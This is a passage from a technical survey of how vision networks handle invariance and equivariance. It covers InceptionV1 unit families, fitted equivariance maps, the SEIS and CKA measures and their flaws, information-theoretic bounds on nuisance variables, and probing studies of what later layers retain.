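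G-EED on the whole layer avoids one part of this problem, since rotating the axes leaves all distances unchanged. It gives 0.44 for both Code A and Code B. But this figure measures only the total change, so a reader can't tell from it that all of the change lies along one direction and none along the other. Quiroga and colleagues list as a limitation that their measure applies only to individual units, and suggest extending the measure to groups of units.

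One way to do so is to search for the weighted sum of units with the smallest variance ratio. This amounts to linear discriminant analysis with each image and its transformed copies as one class. On Code B it finds equal weights and a ratio of 0. In a real layer, the result has to be tested on images that played no part in the search. Suppose the layer has 512 units and the search uses 100 images under three shifts. Each image contributes two independent differences between its shifted versions, 200 in all, so at least 312 dimensions are perpendicular to all of them. Any direction in those dimensions will seem perfectly invariant on these images, even in an untrained network.

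## When a layer's response changes with the input, is information lost or re-encoded?

Suppose mirroring a photograph of a dog changes most of a layer's activations. The layer may have lost information about the dog or re-encoded it in other units. Re-encoding is common in vision networks, and some networks use it to build invariance.

### Families of units

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines InceptionV1, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, unit by unit and traces the weights between its units. An early layer contains units that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit prefers one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. As the picture rotates, the unit that was firing gradually stops and the unit for the next orientation starts. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) counts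 ten of these curve detectors, so a turn of 36 degrees moves each activation to the next unit.

This is equivariance with a very simple $M$, a permutation of the units. Each curve detector is also invariant in other respects. *Curve Detectors* reports that, in tests with synthetic images, colour, brightness and texture made little difference to the response, and the detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii.

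Channel pooling can turn such a family into an invariance, as Code B from the toy world shows. After a ReLU, its first unit fires only for a square on the left and its second only for a square on the right. Their sum is $\sqrt2$ for a square in either place and 0 for a circle. In InceptionV1, units that detect a green-purple boundary at various angles feed a unit that detects a green centre with a purple surround. That unit responds the same way at every angle, and its weights from the boundary units are rotated copies of one pattern.

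The most elaborate case is a detector for dog heads. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other through negative weights, sharpening the contrast between them. Units in the next layer have positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to a dog head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The weights also depend on position. The regions where left-facing and right-facing heads excite the final unit extend from its centre in different directions, so that the snouts meet at the same point.

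The network could have become invariant to the direction of the head much more crudely, with a unit that fires for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout and no earlier layer that separates left from right. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced the more careful solution. They add that some parts of the head also influence the final detectors directly rather than through the two pathways. They had not yet tested their account by editing the weights. The evidence for the curve detectors is stronger. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand, following what they had read off InceptionV1. Its curve units approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

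A network can represent an invariant feature with a single unit in one layer and spread it over several units in the next. InceptionV1 has a car detector in a middle layer that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such unit, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpret this as superposition, since cars and dogs seldom appear together. This is a single example, which they found by inspection.

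Finding families takes a lot of searching too. Some families lack a member, and some units are wired slightly differently from the rest. Rotated copies are common in the early layers, while mirrored pairs become more common in the middle ones. The families in InceptionV1 might also form without augmentation, so they don't contradict Kvinge and colleagues' preliminary search of AlexNet.

### Fitting the map

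We can also estimate $M$ by regression. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi computed activations for many images and their transformed copies, then chose $M$ to make $Mf(x)$ as close as possible to $f(Tx)$.

$M$ is hard to fit because it is so large. Even for a small grid of hand-designed edge features, it had about a million entries, and ordinary least squares overfitted badly. A permutation matrix has only one nonzero entry in each row, so Lenc and Vedaldi allowed each row only a few nonzero entries. With five per row, the fit recovered the exact permutation for a 180-degree rotation, which least squares had failed to find.

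For AlexNet, they built $M$ in two steps. The first moves every position in the feature maps the way $T$ moves the pixels. The second applies a bank of small filters that can mix channels at neighbouring positions. $M$ can therefore represent the effect of rotating the input even when the feature maps both rotate and switch channels. The channel-by-channel comparison used by Kvinge and colleagues would miss this effect.

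They fitted the filters in two ways. One minimised the difference between the predicted and the actual activations. The other inserted $M$ between the early layers $f_1$ and the later layers $f_2$, and trained it so that the whole network classified transformed images correctly:

$$f_2\big(M f_1(T^{-1}x)\big) \approx \text{the correct label of } x.$$

From the third convolutional layer onwards, the second method gave a much lower classification error, even though the first reproduced the activations more closely. Reproducing the activations closely therefore does not guarantee that the later layers can use the result.

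AlexNet misclassified 43% of ordinary test images and 75% of images flipped upside down or rotated by 90 degrees. The table gives the error after $M$ corrected the activations of one layer, and the share of channels that counted as invariant.

| Convolutional layer | Error, vertical flip corrected | Error, 90° turn corrected | Invariant to horizontal flip | Invariant to vertical flip | Invariant to shrinking | Invariant to 90° turn |
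|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 44% | 54% | 55% | 99% | 44% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 51% | 18% | 27% | 11% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 62% | 34% | 77% | 31% |
| 4 | 48% | 49% | 89% | 32% | 98% | 26% |
| 5 | 51% | 53% | 100% | 18% | 98% | 22% |

A linear map $M$ applied to the first layer's output removes all the extra classification error caused by a vertical flip. At the fifth layer, such a map still removes three quarters of the extra error, so most of the information that seemed lost was re-encoded. The remaining error may mean that the fifth layer lost some information, or that it holds the information in a form that no linear $M$ of this kind can convert. The test can also understate the loss, because an $M$ trained on class labels can learn to do a little of the classification itself.

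Lenc and Vedaldi counted a channel as invariant if its own row of $M$ was close to the identity. They ranked the channels by how much of each row lay on the diagonal, replaced the best rows with scaled rows of the identity matrix, and kept as many replacements as they could without degrading performance by more than 5% relative to the fitted $M$. They did this after moving the positions, so the map of an "invariant" channel may still shift or turn with the image, as long as it stays in the same channel. The layers after the convolutional ones use the positions, which would explain why the network misclassified 61% of shrunken images without correction, although about 98% of channels in its last two convolutional layers counted as invariant to shrinking.

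AlexNet dates from 2012, so its results by depth are now of historical interest, but they show that invariance doesn't always change steadily from layer to layer. Invariance to horizontal flips builds up mainly in the third and fourth layers. Invariance to vertical flips and 90-degree turns, which photographs seldom contain, is lower in the fifth layer than in the first. The second layer is less invariant than the first to every transformation tested.

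### When no map can exist

Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, gives the exact condition for $M$ to exist. Whenever two inputs produce the same activations, their transformed versions must do so too:

$$f(x_1) = f(x_2) \ \Rightarrow\ f(Tx_1) = f(Tx_2).$$

If this condition fails, $M$ would have to map one vector to two different vectors. If it holds, some map $M$ exists, though it may be complicated. When the layer and the transformation are both linear, with $f(x) = Wx$, the condition is that $T$ maps the kernel of $W$ (every input that the layer maps to zero) into itself, and then a linear $M$ exists.

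Discarded information matters for equivariance only if the transformation moves it into the part of the input that the layer keeps. For example, a layer might keep only $u$ from an input $x = (u, v)$, such as the left half of a picture. If $T$ changes $u$ and $v$ separately, discarding $v$ does no harm, but if $T$ swaps them, the new activation is $v$, which cannot be predicted from the old one. Sun points out that such a layer can be perfect for a task that needs only $u$ and still have no $M$ for the swap.

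The condition also explains why families of units are useful. A single detector for horizontal curves has no $M$, because it holds no information about the vertical curves that a 90-degree turn would make horizontal, but the whole family of curve detectors has one.

An exactly invariant layer also passes the equivariance test, with $M$ equal to the identity, even though it has lost the nuisance variable completely. A perfect equivariance score therefore doesn't show that a layer still encodes an object's position. Checking that requires a probe for position.

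For changes of hue, $M$ is roughly a rotation rather than the identity or a permutation. Sun varied the hue of rendered objects around the colour wheel, and the features of trained vision networks traced a closed loop. Between 84% and 88% of the variation came from two components, one that goes round once per turn of the wheel and one that goes round twice. The planes in which they rotate were nearly the same for different shapes, with cosines of at least 0.96. A hue change of $\Delta$ therefore acts roughly as a rotation by $\Delta$ in some planes and by $2\Delta$ in others. Much of this structure doesn't come from learning, since an untrained network scored higher on the same measurement than a trained one (0.976 against 0.868). The structure also weakens with depth.

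### SEIS, step by step

Fitting a separate $M$ for every layer and transformation is slow. Lin and colleagues propose a measure, SEIS (Subspace-based Equivariance and Invariance Scores), that estimates how well a linear map could fit, without requiring $T$ to be specified.

SEIS starts with a layer's activations for a batch of $b$ images and for their transformed copies. For each image, the layer produces $c$ channels, each a map with $h \times w$ positions. SEIS arranges the activations for the originals in a matrix $A$ with $hw$ rows, one for each position, and $bc$ columns, one for each map. The matrix $A'$ holds the maps for the transformed images in the same order. SEIS then tests whether a single linear rule for rearranging positions turns the columns of $A$ into the columns of $A'$.

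SEIS next removes noise using singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the spatial patterns in each matrix and ranks them by how much of the variation they account for. SEIS keeps enough of the top patterns to cover 99% of the variation, then describes each map by how strongly each pattern appears in it.

Canonical correlation analysis comes next. It looks for a weighted sum of the patterns in the original maps, with weights $w_1$, and a weighted sum of the patterns in the transformed maps, with weights $v_1$, that correlate as strongly as possible across the columns. It then looks for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on up to $r$ pairs. With $\rho_i$ as the correlation of pair $i$, the two scores are

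$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i, \qquad S_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i\,\frac{|\langle w_i, v_i\rangle|}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

A high $S_{\text{equiv}}$ means that each spatial pattern in the original can be predicted from some pattern in the transformed version. $S_{\text{inv}}$ is meant to be high only if the two patterns are the same.

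To validate the scores, Lin and colleagues directly transformed one convolutional layer's activations for handwritten digits, so that they knew the right answer. With no transformation, both scores were close to 1. After shifts, rotations, scaling, and all three combined, $S_{\text{equiv}}$ stayed above 0.85 and $S_{\text{inv}}$ dropped sharply. For random activations, both were near 0.

They then rotated images by up to 15 degrees, shifted them by up to 5% and changed their scale by up to 10%. In ResNet-18, a residual network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, equivariance fell from about 0.9 in the early layers to about 0.4 in the deep ones, while invariance rose from about 0.1 to about 0.3. Both profiles settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data. Training on images transformed in the same way raised both scores in the deepest layers, equivariance to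 about 0.6 and invariance to about 0.4, so the two properties don't simply trade off against each other.

Other architectures behaved differently. These networks had learned from ImageNet:

| Network | Equivariance with depth | Invariance with depth |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.94, falling to 0.51 | low in the middle, 0.14 at the output |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer for images) | 0.44, rising to about 0.59, then 0.47 | between 0.03 and 0.06 throughout |
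| Mixer-B/16 (fully connected layers across patches and channels) | 0.36, rising to about 0.60 | 0.03, rising to 0.12, then about 0.09 |

Segmentation networks, which label every pixel, have an encoder that shrinks the feature maps and a decoder that enlarges them. In a plain decoder, equivariance fell with depth. In a U-Net, whose decoder also receives the encoder's early maps through skip connections, equivariance fell at first and then recovered, because those maps restored detail lost in the narrow middle of the network.

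### What the SEIS scores can and can't show

The validation only moved activations between positions, but a real transformation can also move them between channels. SEIS pairs each map in $A$ with the map of the same channel in $A'$. If mirroring a photograph moves the response for a dog head from the channel for left-facing heads to the channel for right-facing heads, SEIS compares a map that has a response with one that has none. It then gives a low equivariance score, even though the network has lost no information.

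Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, confirmed this with steerable networks, whose design guarantees that rotating the input rotates the feature maps and mixes their channels by a known rule. SEIS correctly classified a rotation of the grid alone as re-encoding. But when they applied the network's true rule, which also mixes channels, the SEIS equivariance score was low enough to suggest that the information was lost.

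Some of the fall from 0.94 to 0.51 in ResNet-101 may therefore be real loss, and some may be the exchange between channels that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. The vision transformer's low starting score may have a similar explanation. The model cuts the image into 16 × 16 pixel patches, so a small shift mostly moves things around inside a patch, which changes the channels and not the position on the grid. Also, $S_{\text{equiv}}$ measures only linear relations, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

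The invariance score has another problem in its formula as printed. The entries of $w_i$ are weights on the spatial patterns of $A$, while those of $v_i$ are weights on the patterns of $A'$. The two lists of patterns come from separate decompositions, so the cosine of $w_i$ and $v_i$ matches weights by their position in the lists, even though the patterns at the same position may differ.

The formula can indicate perfect invariance for a layer whose activations have all moved. Suppose a grid has two cells, with activations that vary strongly in the left cell and weakly and independently in the right one, and let $T$ swap the cells. The strongest pattern is "left cell" before the swap and "right cell" after it. These two patterns correlate perfectly, so canonical correlation can pair them. Each is first in its own list, so $w_1 = v_1 = (1, 0)$ and their cosine is 1. The second pair also has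 a cosine of 1.

Converting both vectors back to positions on the grid before comparing them fixes this. The first pair then becomes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a cosine of 0. Lin and colleagues describe their score as a comparison of spatial patterns, and their validation shows the sharp drop that the converted version should produce, so their code may well do this conversion. The drop isn't conclusive, because SVD leaves the sign of each pattern arbitrary, and mismatched signs could also lower the cosine. The cosine as printed is also undefined if the two lists differ in length.

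Even the converted cosine can be ambiguous. In the example both correlations equal 1, so canonical correlation could just as well have started with the sum of the two cells. The swap leaves that sum unchanged, so its cosine is 1. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties are likely in early layers, where the correlations are high.

Low values of $S_{\text{inv}}$ also need a baseline. Two random vectors with $k$ entries have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi k)}$. ViT-B/16 normally has 196 patches, so this baseline is 0.06 if SEIS keeps all the patterns. Multiplying by a typical correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 0.03. The reported invariance of 0.03 to 0.06 is close to what unrelated vectors would produce. In the usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR images, the grid shrinks from 1,024 positions to 16, and the random cosine grows from 0.02 to 0.20. After weighting by the correlations,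 this growth could account for some of the rise in invariance from 0.1 to 0.3, though probably not most of it. Schlesinger and colleagues measured an invariance score of 0.08 and an equivariance score of 0.14 for sets of entirely different images.

### Testing for lost information directly

Schlesinger and colleagues start from a consequence of equivariance that doesn't depend on the form of $M$. If $f(Tx) = Mf(x)$ and $M$ is invertible, then each of the two activation vectors determines the other. Write $H$ for the entropy of a variable, the average number of bits needed to specify its value, and $I$ for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. The normalised mutual information between $Y = f(X)$ and $Y' = f(TX)$ is

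$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(Y;Y')}{H(Y)+H(Y')}.$$

The measure equals 1 exactly when $Y$ and $Y'$ determine each other. Any lower value rules out equivariance with an invertible $M$. A value of 1 doesn't prove equivariance, because the relation between $Y$ and $Y'$ might not follow the same composition rules as rotations.

They computed this for all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels and two classic filters. The Laplacian, which measures the difference between a pixel and its surroundings, scored 1 at every quarter turn. A filter for horizontal changes in brightness scored 1 after a half turn, which only reverses the sign of its output. A method that required the output to turn with the image and keep its sign would have given a large error for the half turn. The filter scored 0.195 after a 90-degree turn, because horizontal changes are a poor guide to vertical ones. A layer that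 also contained the filter for vertical changes would pass the test, since each filter's output after the turn could be computed from the other's output before it.

The method works only on very small problems. When nearly every input has a unique output, any pairing of outputs looks perfectly informative. Schlesinger and colleagues shuffled the pairs to destroy any real relation. This reduced the Laplacian's mutual information from 7.3 bits to 0.8 with coarse outputs, but 14.4 bits remained with the full 16-bit outputs. Activations in real networks are continuous, and for them the measure can't distinguish a true relation from a random one.

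For real networks they use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Calculate the dot product between the activations of every pair of original images and put the results in a table $K$. Do the same for the transformed images to get $K'$. After centring both tables,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, K'\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert K'\rVert}.$$

If $M$ is a rotation, reflection or permutation, it preserves dot products, so CKA equals 1 whether $M$ moves activations between positions, channels or both. Unlike SEIS, CKA therefore detects that the steerable networks are equivariant.

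In one comparison on point clouds, $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ was 0 for a network with guaranteed rotation equivariance, 0.009 for an ordinary network trained with rotated copies, 0.042 for one trained without them and 0.46 for an untrained network. An older measure, which requires an assumption about how the features should transform, ranked the equivariant network last and the untrained one first. Augmentation usually raised CKA in the final layer across six kinds of task, with the exception of colourising greyscale images, which agrees with the SEIS results.

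However, CKA doesn't establish whether a network has lost information, and it can be wrong in both directions. When Schlesinger and colleagues randomly relabelled the Laplacian's outputs without merging any, mutual information stayed at its maximum but CKA fell to 0.04. When they instead reduced the resolution of a feature map, which discards detail, the true equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217 but CKA stayed at 0.999. The loss altered every feature slightly and left the similarities between images almost intact, so CKA barely changed.

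Running the network's later layers on the mapped activations provides a check that doesn't depend on any of these distances. Sun found that, on one geometric score, a random orthogonal matrix could match a true change of hue better than a correctly fitted map, yet destroy the network's behaviour when the later layers received its output. Lenc and Vedaldi ran the rest of AlexNet on the corrected activations, a test that would have exposed such a matrix.

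## Can the variation that the output ignores still be read from later layers?

An equivariance test doesn't show whether a layer still holds an object's position, so a researcher has to try to decode the position from the layer. The toy world has an example of each of the three possible outcomes. As before, $s$ is the shape (the content) and $p$ is the position (the nuisance), each either $+1$ or $-1$.

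| Activations | Position | Linear probe for position | Nonlinear decoder for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | removed | right for 2 of 4 pictures | right for 2 of 4 pictures |
| $(s, p)$ | kept, linearly readable | always right | always right |
| $(s, sp)$ | kept, not linearly readable | right for at most 3 of 4 | always right |

The first unit holds the shape in every row, so an output that reads only this unit ignores position. The last row is Code D with shape and position exchanged. In that row, position is the product of the two activations, but no weighted sum of them gives it. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't distinguish the first row from the last, and a nonlinear decoder's success doesn't distinguish the second from the last.

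### The argument for removal

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, gave a theoretical reason to expect the first outcome. They treat the input $x$, the label $y$ and a layer's activations $z$ as random variables, and they allow the layer to add noise. With $I$ for mutual information, their definitions are:

- $z$ is *sufficient* if $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$, so that the layer has lost nothing about the label.
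- $z$ is *minimal* if it is sufficient and no other sufficient representation has a smaller $I(z;x)$.
- $n$ is a *nuisance* if it affects the input but is independent of the label, so that $I(y;n) = 0$.
- $z$ is *invariant* to $n$ if $I(z;n) = 0$, and *maximally insensitive* to $n$ if $I(z;n)$ is as small as sufficiency allows.

For any sufficient $z$, they prove that

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y).$$

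The right-hand side is the layer's surplus, meaning the information it holds about the input beyond what the label requires. The bound follows in a few steps. Since $z$ depends on $n$ and $y$ only through $x$,

$$I(z;x) \ \ge\ I(z;n,y) \ =\ I(z;n) + I(z;y \mid n).$$

Because $y$ and $n$ are independent, the last term is at least $I(z;y)$, which equals $I(x;y)$ by sufficiency. Moving $I(x;y)$ to the other side gives the bound. In the toy world, a picture carries two bits, one of which is its shape. A layer that holds only $s$ has no surplus, so it must be invariant to position. The layer $(s,p)$ has a surplus of one bit, which is the position.

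Achille and Soatto also prove a converse, that some nuisance always accounts for the whole surplus, up to a residual that vanishes when the input determines the label. A sufficient layer is therefore maximally insensitive to nuisances if and only if it is minimal. This nuisance is a mathematical construction and need not be anything as simple as position. A layer with a large surplus must hold information irrelevant to the label, but that information could be about the lighting or the texture of the background.

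Depth helps make a representation insensitive to a nuisance $n$, because information about $n$ cannot increase along a chain of layers. If the last layer is sufficient, it is at least as insensitive to $n$ as every layer before it. A bottleneck between two layers $z_1$ and $z_2$ tightens the limit to $I(z_2;n) \le I(z_1;z_2) - I(x;y)$. Pooling can create a bottleneck by reducing the number of activations, and so can dropout, which silences units at random during training. In a residual network, the chain runs from block to block.

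### Why a trained network need not be minimal

Ordinary training rewards sufficiency and has no explicit term for minimality. To get both, Achille and Soatto minimise

$$H(y \mid z) + \beta\, I(z;x),$$

where $H(y \mid z)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once $z$ is known, and $\beta$ sets the price of holding information about the input. The usual cross-entropy loss corresponds to the first term alone. All three layers in the table above allow perfect classification of shape, so this loss can be equally low for each of them. Achille and Soatto argue that noise during training supplies some of the missing pressure, even without an explicit second term. That would bias a network towards removing nuisances, by an amount that depends on how it was trained. In a network that adds no noise, two photographs almost never produce exactly the same activations, so the activations identify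 the photograph and the surplus is large.

The nuisance also has to be independent of the label, and many variables that seem irrelevant are related to it. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so keeping information about the background can help a network classify them.

A network may also need a nuisance variable partway through the computation. For example, if an intermediate layer has a code like Code D, the network has to keep the position until a later layer has used it to recover the shape.

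The theorem also doesn't distinguish the second row of the table from the third. Achille and Soatto note that any invertible recoding of a layer leaves sufficiency, minimality and invariance unchanged. So a nuisance variable can become easier to read in later layers without contradicting the theorem, as long as the total information about it doesn't grow.

### Networks trained only on category still encode position

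Some of the early evidence that later stages don't simply remove this variation came from neuroscience. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, decoded properties such as position, size and pose from the ventral stream, the series of visual areas in the primate brain most closely associated with recognising objects. Information about these properties became more explicit along the stream, even though none of them determines an object's category. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, point to a more surprising result from the same work, that an artificial network trained only to categorise objects also held this kind of information.

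Thorat and colleagues looked for a reason why later layers would retain variation that the output ignores. They used three-layer recurrent networks, in which each layer also receives signals from its own previous state and from later layers, and ran them for four time steps. Each image contained one intact digit or item of clothing among scrambled pieces of seven others. The intact object could appear in any of four quadrants, in two orientations and two sizes. The training labels gave only the object's category, one of 20, and the trained networks identified it correctly in 81.2% of test images.

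Linear probes could read location, orientation and size from every layer at every time step. Average accuracy rose from 65.2% at the first step to 73.0%, 82.5% and 84.9% at the next three. Each variable had two values, so guessing would give about 50%. These figures are averaged over layers and variables, so they show how accuracy changes over time but not with depth. The increase doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the image enters the network again at each step.

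A probe can read a variable that the network never uses, so Thorat and colleagues also tampered with the recurrent signals. While a network processed one image, they replaced the signals to a layer with those from an image that differed in, for example, the object's location. For comparison, they made an equally large change in a random direction. In the feedback to the input, the misleading location did more damage than the random change at the third and fourth steps, when the network was suppressing most of the clutter in its input. Location, orientation and size also mattered in the signals to the two convolutional layers. The networks had evidently learned to use the object's location to separate it from the clutter, although the location is irrelevant to the label.

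Variation in the training images also affects what can be read from later layers. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, generated images of single objects with a 3D engine, so they knew each object's exact position, distance and rotation. They trained residual networks to estimate one of these properties or the category, then used linear decoders to read the others from a series of layers. In networks trained on category, varying position more during training made it easier to read from the intermediate layers. The networks became more invariant to position, making it harder to read, only in the last two layers, the final averaging step and the output. Networks trained on distance or rotation showed the improvement in the intermediate layers without the decline in the last two.

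The averaging step merges activations from across the image, so it must discard some information about position. But both groups of category networks had this step, so the architecture alone can't explain why the group with more variation became more invariant. Xie and colleagues consider it an open question how large the effect is in the intermediate layers and what mechanism produces it.

### A depth profile for rotations and flips

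Readability also rises and then falls in some networks trained without labels. In *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied small vision transformers trained with MoCo-v3, a method that makes a network's final outputs agree for two altered copies of the same photograph. They compared three additions, AugSelf, STL and their own SER, that encourage the network to retain information about the alterations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a separate predictor correctly identified the rotation or horizontal flip from a layer's activations.

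| Addition to MoCo-v3 | Transformation | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugSelf | rotation | 81.55 | 96.71 | 99.71 | 99.13 | 68.74 |
| STL | rotation | 79.56 | 92.80 | 99.46 | 99.76 | 98.08 |
| SER | rotation | 79.97 | 93.34 | 99.52 | 99.73 | 96.59 |
| AugSelf | flip | 63.24 | 85.66 | 96.48 | 91.51 | 62.68 |
| STL | flip | 62.91 | 82.09 | 88.83 | 97.22 | 83.27 |
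| SER | flip | 63.02 | 78.68 | 92.87 | 96.59 | 75.95 |

If the predictor receives the whole layer, the rise from layer 1 to layer 6 means the rotation became easier to extract, as the classes did in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50. If it receives only one of the transformer's vectors, attention could also have caused the rise by moving information into that vector.

The AugSelf network's drop to 68.74% at layer 12 is harder to interpret, because Lee and colleagues don't state whether the predictor is linear. They say only that they followed Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), whom they also cite for a nonlinear evaluation with a three-layer network. If the predictor is linear, the last layer may have kept the rotation in a form like $(s, sp)$. If it is nonlinear, the layer probably lost the rotation information.

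The table has no row for MoCo-v3 on its own, so it doesn't establish what happens in a network trained purely for invariance. It does show that a network can avoid a late drop in how well rotation can be predicted without becoming worse at classification. With SER, rotation was still 96.59% predictable at layer 12, and a linear classifier reading the last four layers correctly classified 69.28% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 68.44% for plain MoCo-v3.

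SER makes the activations at layer 3 move around the grid as the image is flipped, rotated or rescaled. When Lee and colleagues imposed the same requirement at layer 12 instead, classification accuracy fell to 68.18%. Keeping the nuisance variable near the output apparently lowers accuracy little if its format there is left unconstrained, and somewhat more if training imposes a particular format.

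### Single units lose more than the population

In studies of single units, later layers appear to remove more of this variation. *Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) measured how much information each unit of the classifier VGG-16 carried about simple properties of the image patch it responds to. Information about brightness was highest in the first layer and declined after that. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer, and information about the orientation of edges in the fifth. In the deeper layers, both fell below their level in an untrained network.

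To check that training caused the drop in contrast information, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks with trained weights up to some layer and random weights after it. Information about contrast rose in the random convolutional layers, whereas it fell in the fully trained network. So the trained layers do remove information about contrast from individual units. But Muratore and colleagues decoded only the object's category from groups of units, so their results don't show whether the layers as a whole had lost the contrast.

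Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) measured both in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*. They modelled people playing a game in which a group of birds appears on a screen. The player has to report the direction of the central bird, the target, as quickly as possible and ignore the surrounding birds, called flankers. Jaffe and colleagues fitted a separate seven-layer network to the choices and response times of each of 75 players.

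A linear classifier read the target's direction from the first layer with 27% accuracy, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but it reached at least 97% by the fourth. The flankers' direction and the group's layout became easier to read up to the middle layers, then harder. The position on the screen became easier to read until the second-to-last layer, then slightly harder. The information in single units also rose and then fell, but it fell much more steeply. In the later layers, a linear classifier could still read the flankers' direction well, although the average unit carried little information about it.

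Jaffe and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers spread the variable over many units. Suppose, for example, that each of 100 units holds $0.2p$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single unit gives the correct position 58% of the time. Averaging all 100 units reduces the noise to 0.1, and the sign of the average is correct 98% of the time. A linear probe can then read position easily from all the units together, even though each unit alone reveals little about it.

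But a low average over units doesn't prove that the code is distributed. If one unit in 100 held the position perfectly and the others held nothing, the average would be low and the probe would still succeed. For the target's direction, Jaffe and colleagues have further evidence of a distributed code. In the last convolutional layers, fewer units responded to one direction, more units had complex preferences, and the code occupied more dimensions. For the flankers, the evidence is mainly the gap between single units and the population.

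The flankers are also not a nuisance in the theorem's strict sense. They pointed the same way as the target in about half of the trials, so their direction was a useful clue. The networks also had to reproduce human responses, which are slower and less accurate when the flankers and target point different ways.

Jaffe and colleagues compared the directions in activation space that a linear classifier used for the target with those it used for the flankers. The two sets were closely aligned in the third layer and increasingly perpendicular after that. From the fourth layer on, networks with more closely aligned sets lost more accuracy when the flankers conflicted with the target. How well a linear classifier could read the flankers did not predict this loss, and information in single units predicted it in only one layer. A network can therefore hold a good deal of irrelevant information without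 harm if that information lies outside the directions that later layers use. However, this evidence is a correlation across 75 networks, since Jaffe and colleagues didn't change the alignment directly.

They also trained networks of the same design on the correct answers alone. In the last two convolutional layers, these networks held about as much readable information about the flankers as the networks fitted to people, but single units carried substantially more of it. The more distributed code in the networks fitted to people may therefore result partly from imitating human behaviour.

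### What survives in the class scores

The last place to look for this variation is the logits, the scores a classifier computes for each class just before turning them into probabilities. Specifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, and a minimal representation would contain little else. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to reconstruct photographs from their logits in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*.

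They trained a generator, a network that produces a 64 × 64 image from the logits and 120 random numbers. They also trained a second network, the discriminator, to judge whether an image looked natural and matched the logits, and trained the generator to produce images that the discriminator would accept. On photographs that neither the classifier nor the generator had seen in training, the reconstructions generally preserved colour, texture and background, but did not preserve the left-right orientation of the scene, the number of objects or their exact positions.

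Given the same logits but different random numbers, the generator slightly changed the pose, size and position of objects. It often mirrored the image left to right but did not turn it upside down. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the logits lack information about position and left-right orientation because the classifiers' training included shifted and mirrored copies of images. Xie and colleagues also found a loss of position information in the last two layers.

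How much of the variation survives depends on the training. Teterwak and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-152 with a "robust" one, trained on images with small changes designed to cause errors. Four people each compared the two networks' reconstructions of 64 images, and they judged the robust network's version closer to the original 76.5% of the time.

The robust network's logits also carry some information about brightness, a nuisance variable, which the final step discards. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the class probabilities, so the output is exactly invariant to movement along this direction. Yet when Teterwak and colleagues shifted the logits in this way, the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction changed. Brightening the original photograph also moved the logits along this direction, on average over many photographs. The logits thus resemble the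 $(s,p)$ layer, with brightness in the role of position. Teterwak and colleagues did not test how accurately one could read the brightness of a single photograph from this direction.

For the other details, the reconstructions are weaker evidence. The generator can add what usually accompanies a class, such as water around a fish, even if the logits don't encode it. The resemblance is also incomplete. When Teterwak and colleagues fed reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back into the robust network, it classified only 54% of them correctly. But a detail missing from a reconstruction may still be in the logits. An older decoder captured colour and texture from the same robust network's logits but blurred the shapes of objects, which the new generator recovered much better.

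The generator is nonlinear, so it could succeed whether or not a linear probe could read the same details. Showing that a late layer keeps a nuisance variable in a form like $(s, sp)$ requires running both a linear and a nonlinear decoder on the same layer for the same variable, as Li and colleagues did for the Othello board. None of the vision studies here reports such a comparison. Most of them used linear probes, so their evidence that nuisance variables survive into late layers is mostly for variables that can be read linearly.

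## Does one linear readout of the invariant content work in every context?

A linear probe trained on every context can succeed even if the layer encodes the content differently in each one, as with Code C in the toy world. Anyone who trains a probe on some contexts and uses it in others needs to know how far the direction that encodes the content rotates between them.

Neuroscientists call a variable *abstract* in a brain area or a layer if the same direction encodes it in every context. This doesn't depend on how general the variable is, so even the colour of a car can be abstract in this sense.

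### Two tests for an abstract variable

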